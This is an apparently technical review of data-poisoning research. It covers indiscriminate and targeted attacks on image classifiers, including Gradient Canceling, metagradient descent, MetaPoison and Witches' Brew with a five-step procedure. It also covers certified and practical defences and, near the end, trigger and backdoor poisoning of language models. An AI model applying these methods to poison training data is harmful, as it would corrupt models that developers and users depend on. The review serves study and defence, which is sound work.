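Lowering a model's overall accuracy is harder than changing one prediction, and in 2023 the best attacks still did little damage to deep networks. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reports that an earlier attack, using three poisons for every 100 clean examples, lowered a convolutional network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 1.1 percentage points. Editing the same network's parameters directly lowered accuracy by 25 points, even though it changed the parameters less overall than the poisoning did. Either the poisons had not been optimised well enough, or no set of poisons could produce the more damaging parameters.

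To separate these explanations, Lu and colleagues fix a set of target parameters *w* and ask whether training on poisoned data could end there. Training can settle at *w* only if the gradients of all the examples cancel out:

$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0$$

Here $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples, and ε is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. If some set of poisons satisfies the equation, the parameters are reachable.

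In logistic regression with two classes, the equation leads to a minimum value of ε. Let *m* be the margin of an example, which is positive when the model with parameters *w* classifies it correctly and grows with the model's confidence. The example's loss is log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)), and the inner product of its gradient with *w* is

$$w \cdot g = \frac{-m}{1 + e^{m}}$$

This expression is never below about −0.278, the value it takes near *m* = 1.28. An example that the model already classifies with great confidence has almost no gradient, and one that it misclassifies moves the parameters towards zero. So there is a limit to how strongly any single poison can move the parameters away from zero, wherever the attacker places it. Taking the inner product of the cancellation equation with *w* then gives

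$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{w \cdot g_{\text{clean}}(w)}{0.278}$$

whenever the numerator is positive, meaning that the clean data would pull the parameters back towards zero. Below the threshold τ, no poison can make *w* a stationary point of training, whatever the attacker knows. Least-squares regression has no such threshold. The gradient of its loss grows without limit as a point moves away from the line, so a very small share of poison can produce any parameters if the attacker may place it far enough away.

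Lu and colleagues give a small example with three training points on a line, positive at −1 and 1 and negative at 0. Logistic regression can't separate them and gives every point a two-thirds probability of being positive. Suppose the attacker wants parameters twice as large, which would raise the probability to four-fifths. The threshold is about two-thirds, so the attacker needs about two poisoned points for the three clean ones. Two ordinary positive examples at 0 would be enough, since four of the five points would then be positive. Optimising the poisoned points could not noticeably reduce the amount needed.

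In this example, doubling the parameters doesn't change any classifications. The threshold limits which parameters an attacker can produce, but very different parameters may do the same damage. Lu and colleagues found that halving the target parameters of a digit classifier left its accuracy unchanged and lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. At a budget of 3%, poisons aimed at the smaller parameters reduced accuracy by 44 points, compared with 23 points for poisons aimed at the original ones.

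For neural networks, meeting the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues list thresholds of about 1 to 2.5 for their main tests, so an attacker would need at least roughly as many poisoned examples as clean ones. They calculated these thresholds with the two-class formula because it predicted their results better. The limit they prove for ten-class tasks is about four times lower.

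### Gradient Canceling

The cancellation equation also suggests an attack, which Lu and colleagues call Gradient Canceling. The attacker first finds damaging parameters by editing a trained model directly. Then the attacker holds those parameters fixed and adjusts the poisons by gradient descent to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \big\| g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) \big\|^2$$

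This calculation doesn't include a training run, so it takes much less compute than differentiating through training. To compute $g_{\text{clean}}$, the attacker needs the architecture, the loss and the clean training data. Reaching zero does not guarantee success, because the victim's training may converge to different parameters.

With three poisons per 100 clean examples, Gradient Canceling reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 13.7 points. The earlier attack reduced it by 5.5 points and a version of gradient matching by 6.0. The budget was far below the threshold for reaching the chosen parameters, so the model did not reach them, but the poisons still did more than half the damage of editing the parameters directly. Lu and colleagues conclude that earlier attackers had optimised their poisons poorly. This also makes it more likely that Muñoz-González and colleagues' weak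 result on a deep network in 2017 came from their optimisation rather than from deep networks being especially resilient.

Much of the damage came from poisons that were not valid images. When Lu and colleagues restricted pixel values to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss at the same budget fell from 23 points to 11 for logistic regression on digits, and from 9.6 to 5.9 for a convolutional network. In a separate test, a filter that removes the examples with the most unusual gradients reduced the loss from the unrestricted attack on logistic regression to 13 points. The poisons were not designed to evade the filter, so an attacker who knew about it might have done better.

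### Metagradient descent

Gradient Canceling avoids the question of how training reaches its final parameters. Engstrom and colleagues instead differentiate through the whole training run.

The REPLAY method stores the parameters from only some of the training steps and recomputes the rest. For a run of 1,024 steps divided into 32 segments, it trains the model once and saves the model's state at the start of each segment. It then returns to the start of the last segment, repeats those 32 steps while saving every state, and differentiates back through them. Next it deletes the saved states from that segment and moves on to the one before. For longer runs, it divides the segments again.

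With *k* segments at each level and *T* steps, the method stores about *k* log_*k*(*T*) states at a time and trains the model 1 + log_*k*(*T*) times. For the 1,024-step run with 32 segments, it stores about 64 states and trains the model three times. With two segments at each level, it would store only about 20 states but train the model 11 times. Differentiating each step also takes two to three times as many operations as computing an ordinary gradient.

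An exact metagradient may still be useless to an attacker. Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values for standard training routines. Even a finite metagradient describes only the effect of an extremely small change to the data, and a slightly larger change can produce a quite different model. The attack therefore needs a training routine whose results change smoothly with the data, which they call metasmooth.

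To measure smoothness, they train the same model three times: on the original data, on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and on data shifted twice as far in that direction. They then check whether each parameter moves the same way in the second shift as in the first, giving more weight to parameters that move further. The weighted average is 1 if every parameter keeps its direction and −1 if every parameter reverses.

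Standard routines scored poorly for smoothness, but modest changes helped. The researchers widened the network, scaled down its final outputs, and moved batch normalisation, which rescales the network's intermediate values, from after the nonlinear functions to before them. The smoothest routines were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and metagradients were much more effective at increasing their loss.

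For the poisoning test, Engstrom and colleagues trained a small residual network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and let the attacker replace 1,000 of them, or 2.5%. The attack started with the first 1,000 training images. At each iteration, it trained a new model on the current data, computed the metagradient of the loss on separate validation images, and moved every pixel and label in those 1,000 training images a small step in the direction that increased that loss. It then returned the pixel values to the valid range and the labels to valid probabilities.

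Accuracy on test images fell from 92.4% to 78%, a loss more than five times as large as the poisoned share of the data. Under the same pixel limits, Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy by less than one point. Lu and colleagues had reported a much larger loss from Gradient Canceling. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to the pixel limits, which is consistent with the weaker results Lu and colleagues obtained when they restricted pixels.

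The attacker could also use poisons that did not resemble the images they replaced and give them incorrect labels. The attack could even split a label between several classes, which many labelled datasets cannot record. Lu and colleagues had changed only the images in their tests, so control of the labels may explain part of the metagradient attack's advantage. A developer who inspected the data might notice such poisons more easily than clean-label ones.

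Engstrom and colleagues gave the attacker the full training set and the learning algorithm, including the architecture, loss, optimiser and augmentation. They withheld the test images but provided validation images from the same source. The attacker did not need to know the victim's random choices. Each iteration started from new random parameters and a new data order, and the poisons worked across these changes. Starting parameters and data order are among the hardest things for an outsider to discover, so the attack depends less on the details of a private run than REPLAY's need to repeat each run exactly might suggest.

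To test how much the attack depends on a metasmooth routine, Engstrom and colleagues added the finished poisons to the training data of a corresponding standard routine, with the usual pooling, normalisation and output scale. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so the attack kept about 70% of its effect. The two routines were still very similar and used the same clean data, so this tests an attacker who has a few settings wrong rather than one who knows little about the victim.

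The experiment was also small by current standards. Engstrom and colleagues reported poisoning results only for the image network. They computed metagradients for a two-billion-parameter language model as well, but used them to select helpful fine-tuning data.

### Turning malicious gradients into images

In some forms of distributed training, participants send the developer gradients instead of data. A malicious participant can send any list of numbers, which researchers have long known can make a model useless. A poisoner who can submit only examples has less freedom, because many lists of numbers are not the gradient of any image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters.

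Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested how much this restriction weakens the attacker. At each training step, they used one of three known methods to calculate a malicious gradient. They then optimised a few images to produce gradients as close as possible to the malicious one, and added those images to the victim's batch. They adapted this technique of matching gradients from privacy research, where attackers use it to reconstruct private training images from gradients.

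One of the three methods was much more effective than the others. It takes the average clean gradient and shifts each entry by a multiple of that entry's usual variation, so that the result does not look extreme. With plain stochastic gradient descent and 1% poison in each batch, three of four runs diverged, although every poison was a valid image. The other two methods only slowed training with the same share of poison.

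Bouaziz and colleagues could not make training collapse when the victim used Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients and so prevents sudden large steps. With 20% poison, the best validation accuracy fell from 67% to 62%, and the model took 22 passes through the data to peak instead of four. Malicious gradients sent directly, rather than through poisoned data, reduced accuracy to the level of guessing even with Adam. The collapse therefore depended on a choice of optimiser that many developers do not make.

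Bouaziz and colleagues describe their setting as a worst case. The attacker knows the model's current parameters and can add new poisons at every step. The attacker doesn't see the clean images in the batch, but has a separate set of images from the same source. Watching a training run and intervening throughout requires far more access than submitting a fixed set of poisons before training starts.

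The attack creates new poisons at every step, so even at 1%, a full run of 50 passes through the data would use about half as many different poisons as there are clean images. The result shows that ordinary images can be as destructive as arbitrary gradients in some conditions, but it gives little indication of what a fixed 1% of a dataset could do.

### Guarantees that hold whatever the attacker knows

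A successful attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, because a better attack may exist. Certified defences give an upper bound by proving that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts and trains one classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, and the classifiers decide by vote. Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 140 of 250 classifiers vote for "dog" and 100 for "cat", an attacker has to change 20 votes even to produce a tie. The guarantee does not depend on how the attacker designed the poisons, so it holds against an attacker who knows the architecture, the parameters, the data and the defence.

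The guarantees are weak at realistic budgets. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's defence could certify at least half of the test images against only nine insertions or deletions in a training set of 50,000. The metagradient attack altered 1,000 images, which amounts to 2,000 changes because each alteration counts as one deletion and one insertion. The same defence could certify half of a set of handwritten digits against more than 500 changes, because classifiers for that easier task remain accurate when each is trained on only a small part of the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) increased the share of CIFAR-10 images certified at a given budget by at most 3.87 percentage points.

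The protection also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. In Lu and colleagues' tests on digits, dividing the data among 3,000 convolutional networks reduced it from 99.1% to 93.2%. Gradient Canceling with a budget of 0.8% then lowered the defended system's accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a single network. This left the defended system at about 92% and the undefended one at about 96%. The defended system would be more accurate only against a much stronger attack.

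Other researchers directly calculate limits on how much poisoning can affect gradient-based training. Sosnin et al. (2025), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, bound a model's worst behaviour over all the parameters that poisoning could produce. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) explicitly assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, starting parameters, data and hyperparameters. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method for certifying standard training without modifying it. A defender has good reason to assume the attacker knows everything, because a guarantee that depends on the attacker's ignorance could fail if information leaks.

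For an attack, the same assumption leaves open whether anyone could carry it out. The researchers gave themselves this access, so their success rates do not measure how easily an outsider could obtain it. The feature-collision attacker needed a public network but no training data, whereas the metagradient attacker needed the data and the learning algorithm but no information about the victim's random choices. Bouaziz and colleagues list using a surrogate model's parameters instead of the victim's as future work. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that most existing attacks, including their own, assume a fixed architecture and access to the clean training data, and "hence may not always be realistic".

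## Image experiments in which the attacker works from a substitute model

A substitute model that the attacker has trained or downloaded differs from the victim's model even when it has the right architecture and data, because the two start from different random parameters and are trained on the data in a different order. An outsider may also have the wrong architecture, augmentation or data. Image classifiers take so little compute to train that researchers can change one of these at a time, retrain the victim's model and measure how often the attack still succeeds. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2020, and later experiments extend it to newer networks and physical objects.

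### MetaPoison

Feature collision fails when the victim trains every layer from scratch. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) got clean-label poisons to work in that setting by simulating the next few steps of training. The attacker starts from a surrogate's current parameters, takes two ordinary gradient steps on data that include the poisons, and measures the loss on the target image with the attacker's label. Differentiating back through the two steps gives the change to make to each poison's pixels.

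Poisons made on a single surrogate were fitted to that network at one point in its training and failed on networks with different starting parameters. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training, and averaged the attacker's loss over all of them. After every change to the poisons, each surrogate trained for one more pass through the clean data, and any that had reached the last stage restarted from new random parameters. Looking only a few training steps ahead may also help, because an exact derivative of one long run would fit the poisons to that run's random choices.

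The researchers altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (1%) and trained the victim models from new random parameters. The victim models gave the target image the attacker's label in 40% to 90% of trials, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. Most victims used the surrogates' training settings and no augmentation. Changing the learning rate or batch size, or adding augmentation, reduced success only moderately.

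The attack took a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues needed about six hours on a graphics processor to make 500 poisons for a small network. Geiping and colleagues put the total, including training the surrogates, at about 8,900 passes through the training data, and estimate that a similar attack on ImageNet would take one processor more than 500 days.

### Matching gradients

Several of the same researchers developed *Witches' Brew* later in 2020 to avoid this computation. If the attacker could add the target image under the wrong label, its gradient would move the parameters towards the attacker's goal at every step. Geiping and colleagues alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction.

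Write $g_{\text{target}}$ for the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the loss on the target image with the attacker's label. Write $g_{\text{poison}}$ for the sum of the gradients of the poisons with their own, correct labels. The attacker minimises

$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_{\text{poison}}}{\|g_{\text{target}}\| \, \|g_{\text{poison}}\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the objective is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The attack has five steps.

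1. The attacker trains or downloads one clean model and keeps its parameters fixed.
2. From the class whose label the target should receive, the attacker picks the images to alter and adds small random changes to them.
3. The attacker shifts and crops each poison at random, sometimes flips it, and computes the objective on the result. These operations imitate the victim's augmentation, and the attacker differentiates through them to reach the original pixels.
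4. The attacker moves the pixels a short way in the direction that lowers the objective, returns any that have changed too much to the permitted range, and goes back to step 3, 250 times in all.
5. The attacker repeats the procedure from eight random starts and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest objective.

The objective ignores the lengths of the gradients, which vary greatly during training. When Geiping and colleagues compared the full gradients instead, success on a ResNet-18 fell from 91% to 61%, although this version did better on very narrow networks.

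To make the poisoned images, the attacker needs only the target, the images to alter and one trained model, which someone else may have published. The attacker doesn't use the clean training data directly. For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues downloaded standard pretrained models and made the poisoned images in less than four hours of processor time.

### Why aligned gradients can be enough

The victim never computes the attacker's loss, so it is not obvious that training would lower it. Geiping and colleagues prove that it does under certain conditions. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss, $g_{\text{train}}$ the gradient of the victim's training loss, φ the angle between them, and *K* a limit on how quickly $g_{\text{adv}}$ can change as the parameters move. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η,

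$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{t+1}) \le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_t) - \eta\, \|g_{\text{adv}}\|\, \|g_{\text{train}}\| \cos\varphi + K \eta^2\, \|g_{\text{train}}\|^2$$

The term with the cosine is the attacker's gain. The last term is an allowance for curvature, and it shrinks faster than the gain as η gets smaller. The attacker's loss is therefore certain to fall whenever

$$K\eta < \frac{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|} \cos\varphi$$

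If this holds at every step by some margin, and the cosine eventually stays above a fixed positive number, then $g_{\text{adv}}$ shrinks to zero. The victim's ordinary training then reaches a point where small changes to the parameters no longer lower the attacker's loss.

The strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned throughout training. The attacker aligns them at one set of parameters, but the victim's run starts from a different set and passes through thousands more. The proof also concerns the gradient of all the training data, whereas the attacker controls perhaps 1% of the examples.

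Geiping and colleagues support the assumption empirically rather than proving it. They tracked the average cosine during the training of a clean and a poisoned ResNet-18. Both averages were positive early on, but the clean model's later turned negative, which means further training on clean data would raise the attacker's loss. The poisoned model's stayed positive to the end.

### The cost of the wrong augmentation

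Geiping and colleagues tested how much an attacker loses by ignoring data augmentation. They made poisons for ten randomly chosen targets in CIFAR-10 and trained eight victim models on each poisoned set. The attacker knew the victim's architecture and altered 1% of the images, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the victim used no augmentation. When the victim cropped and flipped images, the success rate was 32.5% if the attacker ignored this and 91.25% if the attacker imitated it. An attacker who ignored the augmentation but used eight substitute models succeeded 79% of the time, with much more computation.

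An attacker who wrongly assumes that the victim uses data augmentation can do worse than one who wrongly assumes the opposite. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, used gradient matching to make a network misclassify photographs of a particular car. The success rate was 82% when both attacker and victim used augmentation, 39% when only the victim did, and 12% when only the attacker did. They suggest that an attacker who does not know whether the victim uses augmentation should leave it out.

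Random cropping and flipping are standard for image classifiers, so an outsider could guess them. A developer's less common processing steps would be harder to guess, and these experiments suggest that even a simple mismatch can cut the attack's success by more than half.

### The cost of the wrong architecture

By 2020, researchers had tested their attacks under such different conditions that the published success rates were hard to compare, so Schwarzschild and colleagues built a common benchmark. They test every attack on the same 100 random combinations of target and images to alter, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most eight brightness levels. The attacker receives one ResNet-18. In some tests, the victim keeps the early layers of a pretrained network frozen and trains only the last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In others, the victim trains a new network on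 all the CIFAR-10 training images, 500 of them poisoned.

Two of the attacks extend feature collision. Convex polytope surrounds the target with poisons in the network's feature space, and bullseye polytope places the target at the centre of the poisons. The table gives each attack's success rate.

| Attack | Frozen layers that the attacker has | Frozen layers of another architecture | Training from scratch, average of three architectures |
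|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The bullseye polytope attack's success rate fell by nine-tenths when the frozen layers came from a different architecture and nothing else changed, because the attack, like feature collision, depends on one network's features.

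Gradient matching was the only attack that still worked when the victim's model was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of attacks depends on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran only 25 trials on TinyImageNet, and the attacker's model had the same architecture as the victim's.

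Results for gradient matching differ greatly between victims, which the average does not show. Geiping and colleagues ran the from-scratch test themselves and report the results for each architecture separately. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with an objective that also compares the lengths of the gradients.

| Surrogates | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
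| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |
| One ResNet-18, objective of Chen and colleagues | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Four ResNet-18s, objective of Chen and colleagues | 61% | 57% | 19% |

Adding more surrogates of the same design made the poisons less dependent on one network's random initialization but did not improve their success against VGG11. The mixed ensemble worked on VGG11 because it contained two VGG11s. This result shows what an attacker can do when the candidate architectures include the victim's, but it does not measure success against a design the attacker has never seen.

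Attackers have no reliable rule for choosing the surrogate. Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on a small residual network worked on a VGG network more than 70% of the time, while poisons made on the VGG network did much worse on the residual network. They suggest that the VGG network's lack of batch normalisation may be the reason. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, chose VGG11 as their surrogate because its poisons transferred best. An attacker who cannot test against the victim has to guess which result applies.

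In nearly all these tests, the surrogate and the victim trained on the same clean images, which an outsider to a closed pipeline would not have. In one small ImageNet test, Geiping and colleagues trained the surrogate on a random half of the data and the victim on another random half, which also removed half of the poisons. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs. When each model trained on 30% of the data, it succeeded in 60%. There were only five runs, and both halves came from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would perform with a surrogate trained on images from a different source.

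### Why poisons transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a simple account of what a surrogate preserves. Let *g* be the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to a poison's pixels, calculated for the victim's model, and let $\hat{g}$ be the same gradient calculated for the surrogate. This is the attacker's gradient from the bilevel problem, so it includes the response of training to the poison. An attacker who changes the poison by a small distance ε in the direction of $\hat{g}$ raises the objective on the victim's model by about

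$$\varepsilon\, \frac{\hat{g} \cdot g}{\|\hat{g}\|} = \varepsilon\, \|g\| \cos\psi$$

where ψ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew *g* would gain ε‖*g*‖, so the surrogate preserves a share of the effect equal to the cosine. At 60 degrees the attacker keeps half of it, and beyond 90 degrees the change works against the attack.

Demontis and colleagues measure alignment between the gradients of two models, whereas gradient matching in *Witches' Brew* aligns the poisons' gradient with the target's inside one model.

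The formula also includes the length of *g*, which depends only on the victim. Models with weaker penalties on their parameters tend to have longer gradients, and in the experiments they were easier to poison than more strongly penalised models of the same type. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the stability of the surrogate's loss. If the loss changes a lot when the attacker trains the surrogate on a different sample, a poison that looks effective on one surrogate may work poorly on the next model.

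One study tested whether gradient alignment explains how well poisoning transfers between models, using attacks that lower overall accuracy. The researchers made poisons on linear classifiers and support vector machines, using 500 images of handwritten 8s and 9s, and inserted them into the training data of other models. The more closely the substitute's gradients aligned with the victim's, the more of the damage carried over. The best substitutes usually had regularization penalties about as strong as the victim's, so knowing even that one setting helps an attacker.

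In some cases, poisons computed on a surrogate model did more damage than those computed on the victim's own model. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother surrogates, on which the optimisation is less likely to stop at a poor solution. An attacker who knows the victim's exact gradient therefore does not necessarily produce the strongest poison.

These poisoning experiments use neural networks only as victims, and the networks largely resisted poisons made on strongly regularised linear models. The theory probably explains why poisons made on ResNet-18 work on MobileNet-V2, which has a similar design, but fail on VGG11. However, the experiments did not test the theory on deep surrogates. An attacker without the victim's gradient cannot measure the cosine between it and the surrogate's gradient. The closest alternative is to measure the cosine between the gradients of several of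 the attacker's own models.

### Larger datasets

*Witches' Brew* advanced on earlier work mainly by succeeding on ImageNet. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.05% of the training images, changing each pixel by at most eight brightness levels, and 80% of attacks on a newly trained ResNet-18 succeeded. They usually ran ten cases on ImageNet with one victim model for each, so the 80% probably means eight successes out of ten.

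Gradient matching alters only images from the class whose label the attacker wants, so the poisoning budget is a much larger share of that class than of the whole dataset. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly 1,200 images each, so changing 0.05% of the dataset means changing about 600 images, or half of one class. The usual 1% of CIFAR-10 is a tenth of a class. To make a model classify an otter as a Labrador retriever, the attacker would need to control about half of the Labrador photographs that the developer collects.

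Huang and colleagues spread the poisons over all ten classes of CIFAR-10 rather than concentrating them. The attack produced the attacker's chosen label 40% to 50% of the time, but the poisons made up 10% of the dataset.

Attacking several targets at once also requires a larger budget. By poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues changed the label of a single target in 90% of trials. When they divided the same budget among four unrelated targets, each target's label changed in only 36% of trials.

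### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates depend heavily on which targets the researchers choose. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, applied gradient matching to 100 photographs of planes in CIFAR-10 and tried to get each one misclassified under each of the nine wrong labels. The attacker knew the training data, architecture and training settings but not the victim's random choices. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack worked on all eight victims in 59% of cases and less than 40% of the time in 17% of cases.

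Xu and colleagues could partly predict which photographs would be easier to target without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models and counted how often the models labeled each photograph correctly throughout training. Attacks on the 50 plane photographs with the highest counts succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 94% for the 50 with the lowest.

The second figure may overstate the poisons' effect, because clean models sometimes gave these difficult photographs the attacker's label anyway. This happened for 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of photograph and label across all ten classes, and the researchers excluded these from a later analysis.

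A target's difficulty matters more when the attacker has few poisons. With a poison budget of 1%, attacks on dog photographs almost always succeeded, both for the photographs that clean models found easiest to classify and for those they found hardest. With 0.1%, the success rate was 26% for the easiest photographs and 66% for the hardest. Difficulty did not predict success on TinyImageNet, where the clean models had learned less well.

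An attacker could use surrogate models to make the same count and pick a vulnerable target. Choosing a target this way doesn't help someone who needs one particular object to pass, such as the bag in the luggage example.

### Physical objects and newer networks

Photographs of a real bag also differ from one another. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when they flipped the target image left to right. Chen and colleagues used the original *Witches' Brew* method to make poisons from one photograph of a car, and these worked mainly on photographs taken from similar angles.

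The attacker then had ten photographs of the car from different sides, and the test used the other 90 or so. The objective also changed. A correctly labelled image usually has a short gradient because the network already classifies it well, so even a gradient that points in the right direction may have too little influence on training. The new objective multiplies the cosine term by the squared distance between the gradients, which makes the poisons' gradients longer as well as better aligned. The attacker also retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data several times while crafting the poisons.

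With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this raised the attack's success rate on a ResNet-18 from 82% to 90% of the test photographs, and by an average of 19 percentage points across four architectures. Networks trained without poisons gave the attacker's label to about 1% of the photographs or fewer. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the success rate was 56%, with poisons amounting to half of one class. Two attacks on the full ImageNet reached 99% and 100%, but each was a single trial.

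The surrogates in the 2020 experiments were all convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. Many newer image models use attention layers, which relate distant parts of an image and are also the basis of language models. Chen and colleagues made poisons on VGG11, a design from 2014, and tested them on other architectures trained on the same data. The success rate was 80% on ResNet-18, 61% on LeViT-384, which combines convolution with attention, and 41% on Swin V2, a larger attention-based model. Poisons therefore transfer less well to newer designs but still often work, at least when the attacker has the victim's clean dataset.

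### Defences and their price

Geiping and colleagues found that a defence that discards the images whose features lie furthest from the rest of their class works poorly against gradient matching. They poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, all of it in one class, so that two in five images in that class were poisons. Among the 500 most unusual images in the class, the filter caught 248 poisons, and random selection would have caught 200. The filter fails because gradient matching, unlike feature collision, does not move the poisons towards the target in feature space.

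Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the model by capping the size of gradients and adding random noise to them. In experiments by Geiping and colleagues, the attack's success fell below 15% only when there was enough noise to lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knew the noise level could recover some of the lost success by adding similar noise while crafting the poisons.

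Defences that reduced accuracy less than differential privacy did were more effective against the attack on photographs of cars. Chen and colleagues tried one that identifies and drops suspected poisons during training, but it still left about 20% of the target photographs misclassified. They also tried processing every training image before use.

| Processing of training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
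|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 90.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| Fewer colour levels | 89.3% | 2.5% |
| JPEG compression | 83.6% | 0.1% |

Reducing the number of colour levels nearly eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy by less than three points, probably because rounding the pixel values erases most of the attacker's small changes. The attacker in this test had not prepared for the processing. Someone who knew about it could try to include it in the optimisation, as *Witches' Brew* does with cropping and flipping, although rounding is harder to differentiate through. An outsider who does not know that a developer reduces colours or recompresses images would have no reason to try this.

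## Language-model experiments in which the attacker works from a substitute model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, as they could a pixel, so gradient methods designed for images need a further step that turns the result back into words. The attack can lose much of its effect in that step. Language models also take far more computing power to train than image classifiers, so researchers have run fewer experiments on them, mostly with small models.

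### Why text is harder to optimise

Each token has an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers learned in training. The attacker's loss changes smoothly with these numbers, so the attacker can calculate a gradient for each position in a poison. But a short step along the gradient gives a list of numbers that matches no token. The attacker can't try every text either, since a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens allows about $10^{1201}$ passages of 256 tokens.

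Some attackers use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another. If the current token has embedding *e* and the new one has embedding *e′*, the attacker's loss should change by about

$$(e' - e) \cdot \nabla_e L_{\text{adv}}$$

This calculation takes so little compute that the attacker can rank every token in the vocabulary. However, it is reliable only for small changes, and the embeddings of two words may be far apart.

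Other attackers let each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens, adjust the weights by gradient descent, and then choose a single token for each position. The best mixture may not be close to any real text.

Both methods can fail even in a very simple case. Suppose that an embedding *e* is a single number, the only two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1, and the attacker's loss is (*e* − ½)². An even mixture of the tokens reduces the loss to zero, but the attacker has to submit one token or the other, and either gives a loss of 0.25. At *e* = 0 the slope is −1, so the replacement estimate is that switching tokens will lower the loss by 1, but the loss stays the same.

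### Earlier attacks on text

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used the replacement estimate to attack a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They wanted it to label any sentence containing a certain film title as positive. They required that none of the poisons contain the title, so that a developer who noticed the problem could not find them by searching for the title.

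They began with negative sentences that contained the title, labelled them positive, and replaced tokens one at a time until none of the title remained. For each replacement, they differentiated through one training step, much as MetaPoison does through two steps. They then took the 50 tokens with the best predicted effect and calculated the attacker's loss for each, which corrects some of the estimate's errors. As in MetaPoison, they averaged the gradient over several surrogates.

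Adding 50 of these poisons to 67,439 training examples made a retrained classifier misclassify 49% of the negative test sentences that contained the title. Fifty poisons that included the title made it misclassify all of them. The victim model had the same architecture as the surrogates, and Wallace and colleagues thought an attacker could probably guess that architecture. They acknowledged that attacking a production system would also require some knowledge of its training data.

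By 2023 the models of interest had more than ten billion parameters, and Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, considered differentiating through training intractable at that size. They instead worked out that the examples with the largest gradient in a simple linear classifier are those that mention the trigger phrase often and that the classifier gets wrong. They used this rule to search existing text for examples, without computing a gradient in the attack itself. To estimate which examples would be misclassified, they used a language model they had trained themselves.

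In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used gradients to search for a trigger that already pushed the model towards the attacker's answer, rather than to predict the effect of training. They then added the trigger to about 40 training examples, or 1% of the data. Their attacker can query the victim model for its losses and gradients. They call this gray-box access, but a commercial service that returns only text does not provide it.

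### Planting a secret during pretraining

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient matching to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. Three of the researchers had earlier turned malicious gradients into poisoned images, but this work had a defensive purpose. The owner of a dataset plants a secret in it, made up of a random prompt and a random response, and later checks whether a company's model gives that response to that prompt. The researchers note that an attacker could use the same method to plant biases or vulnerabilities.

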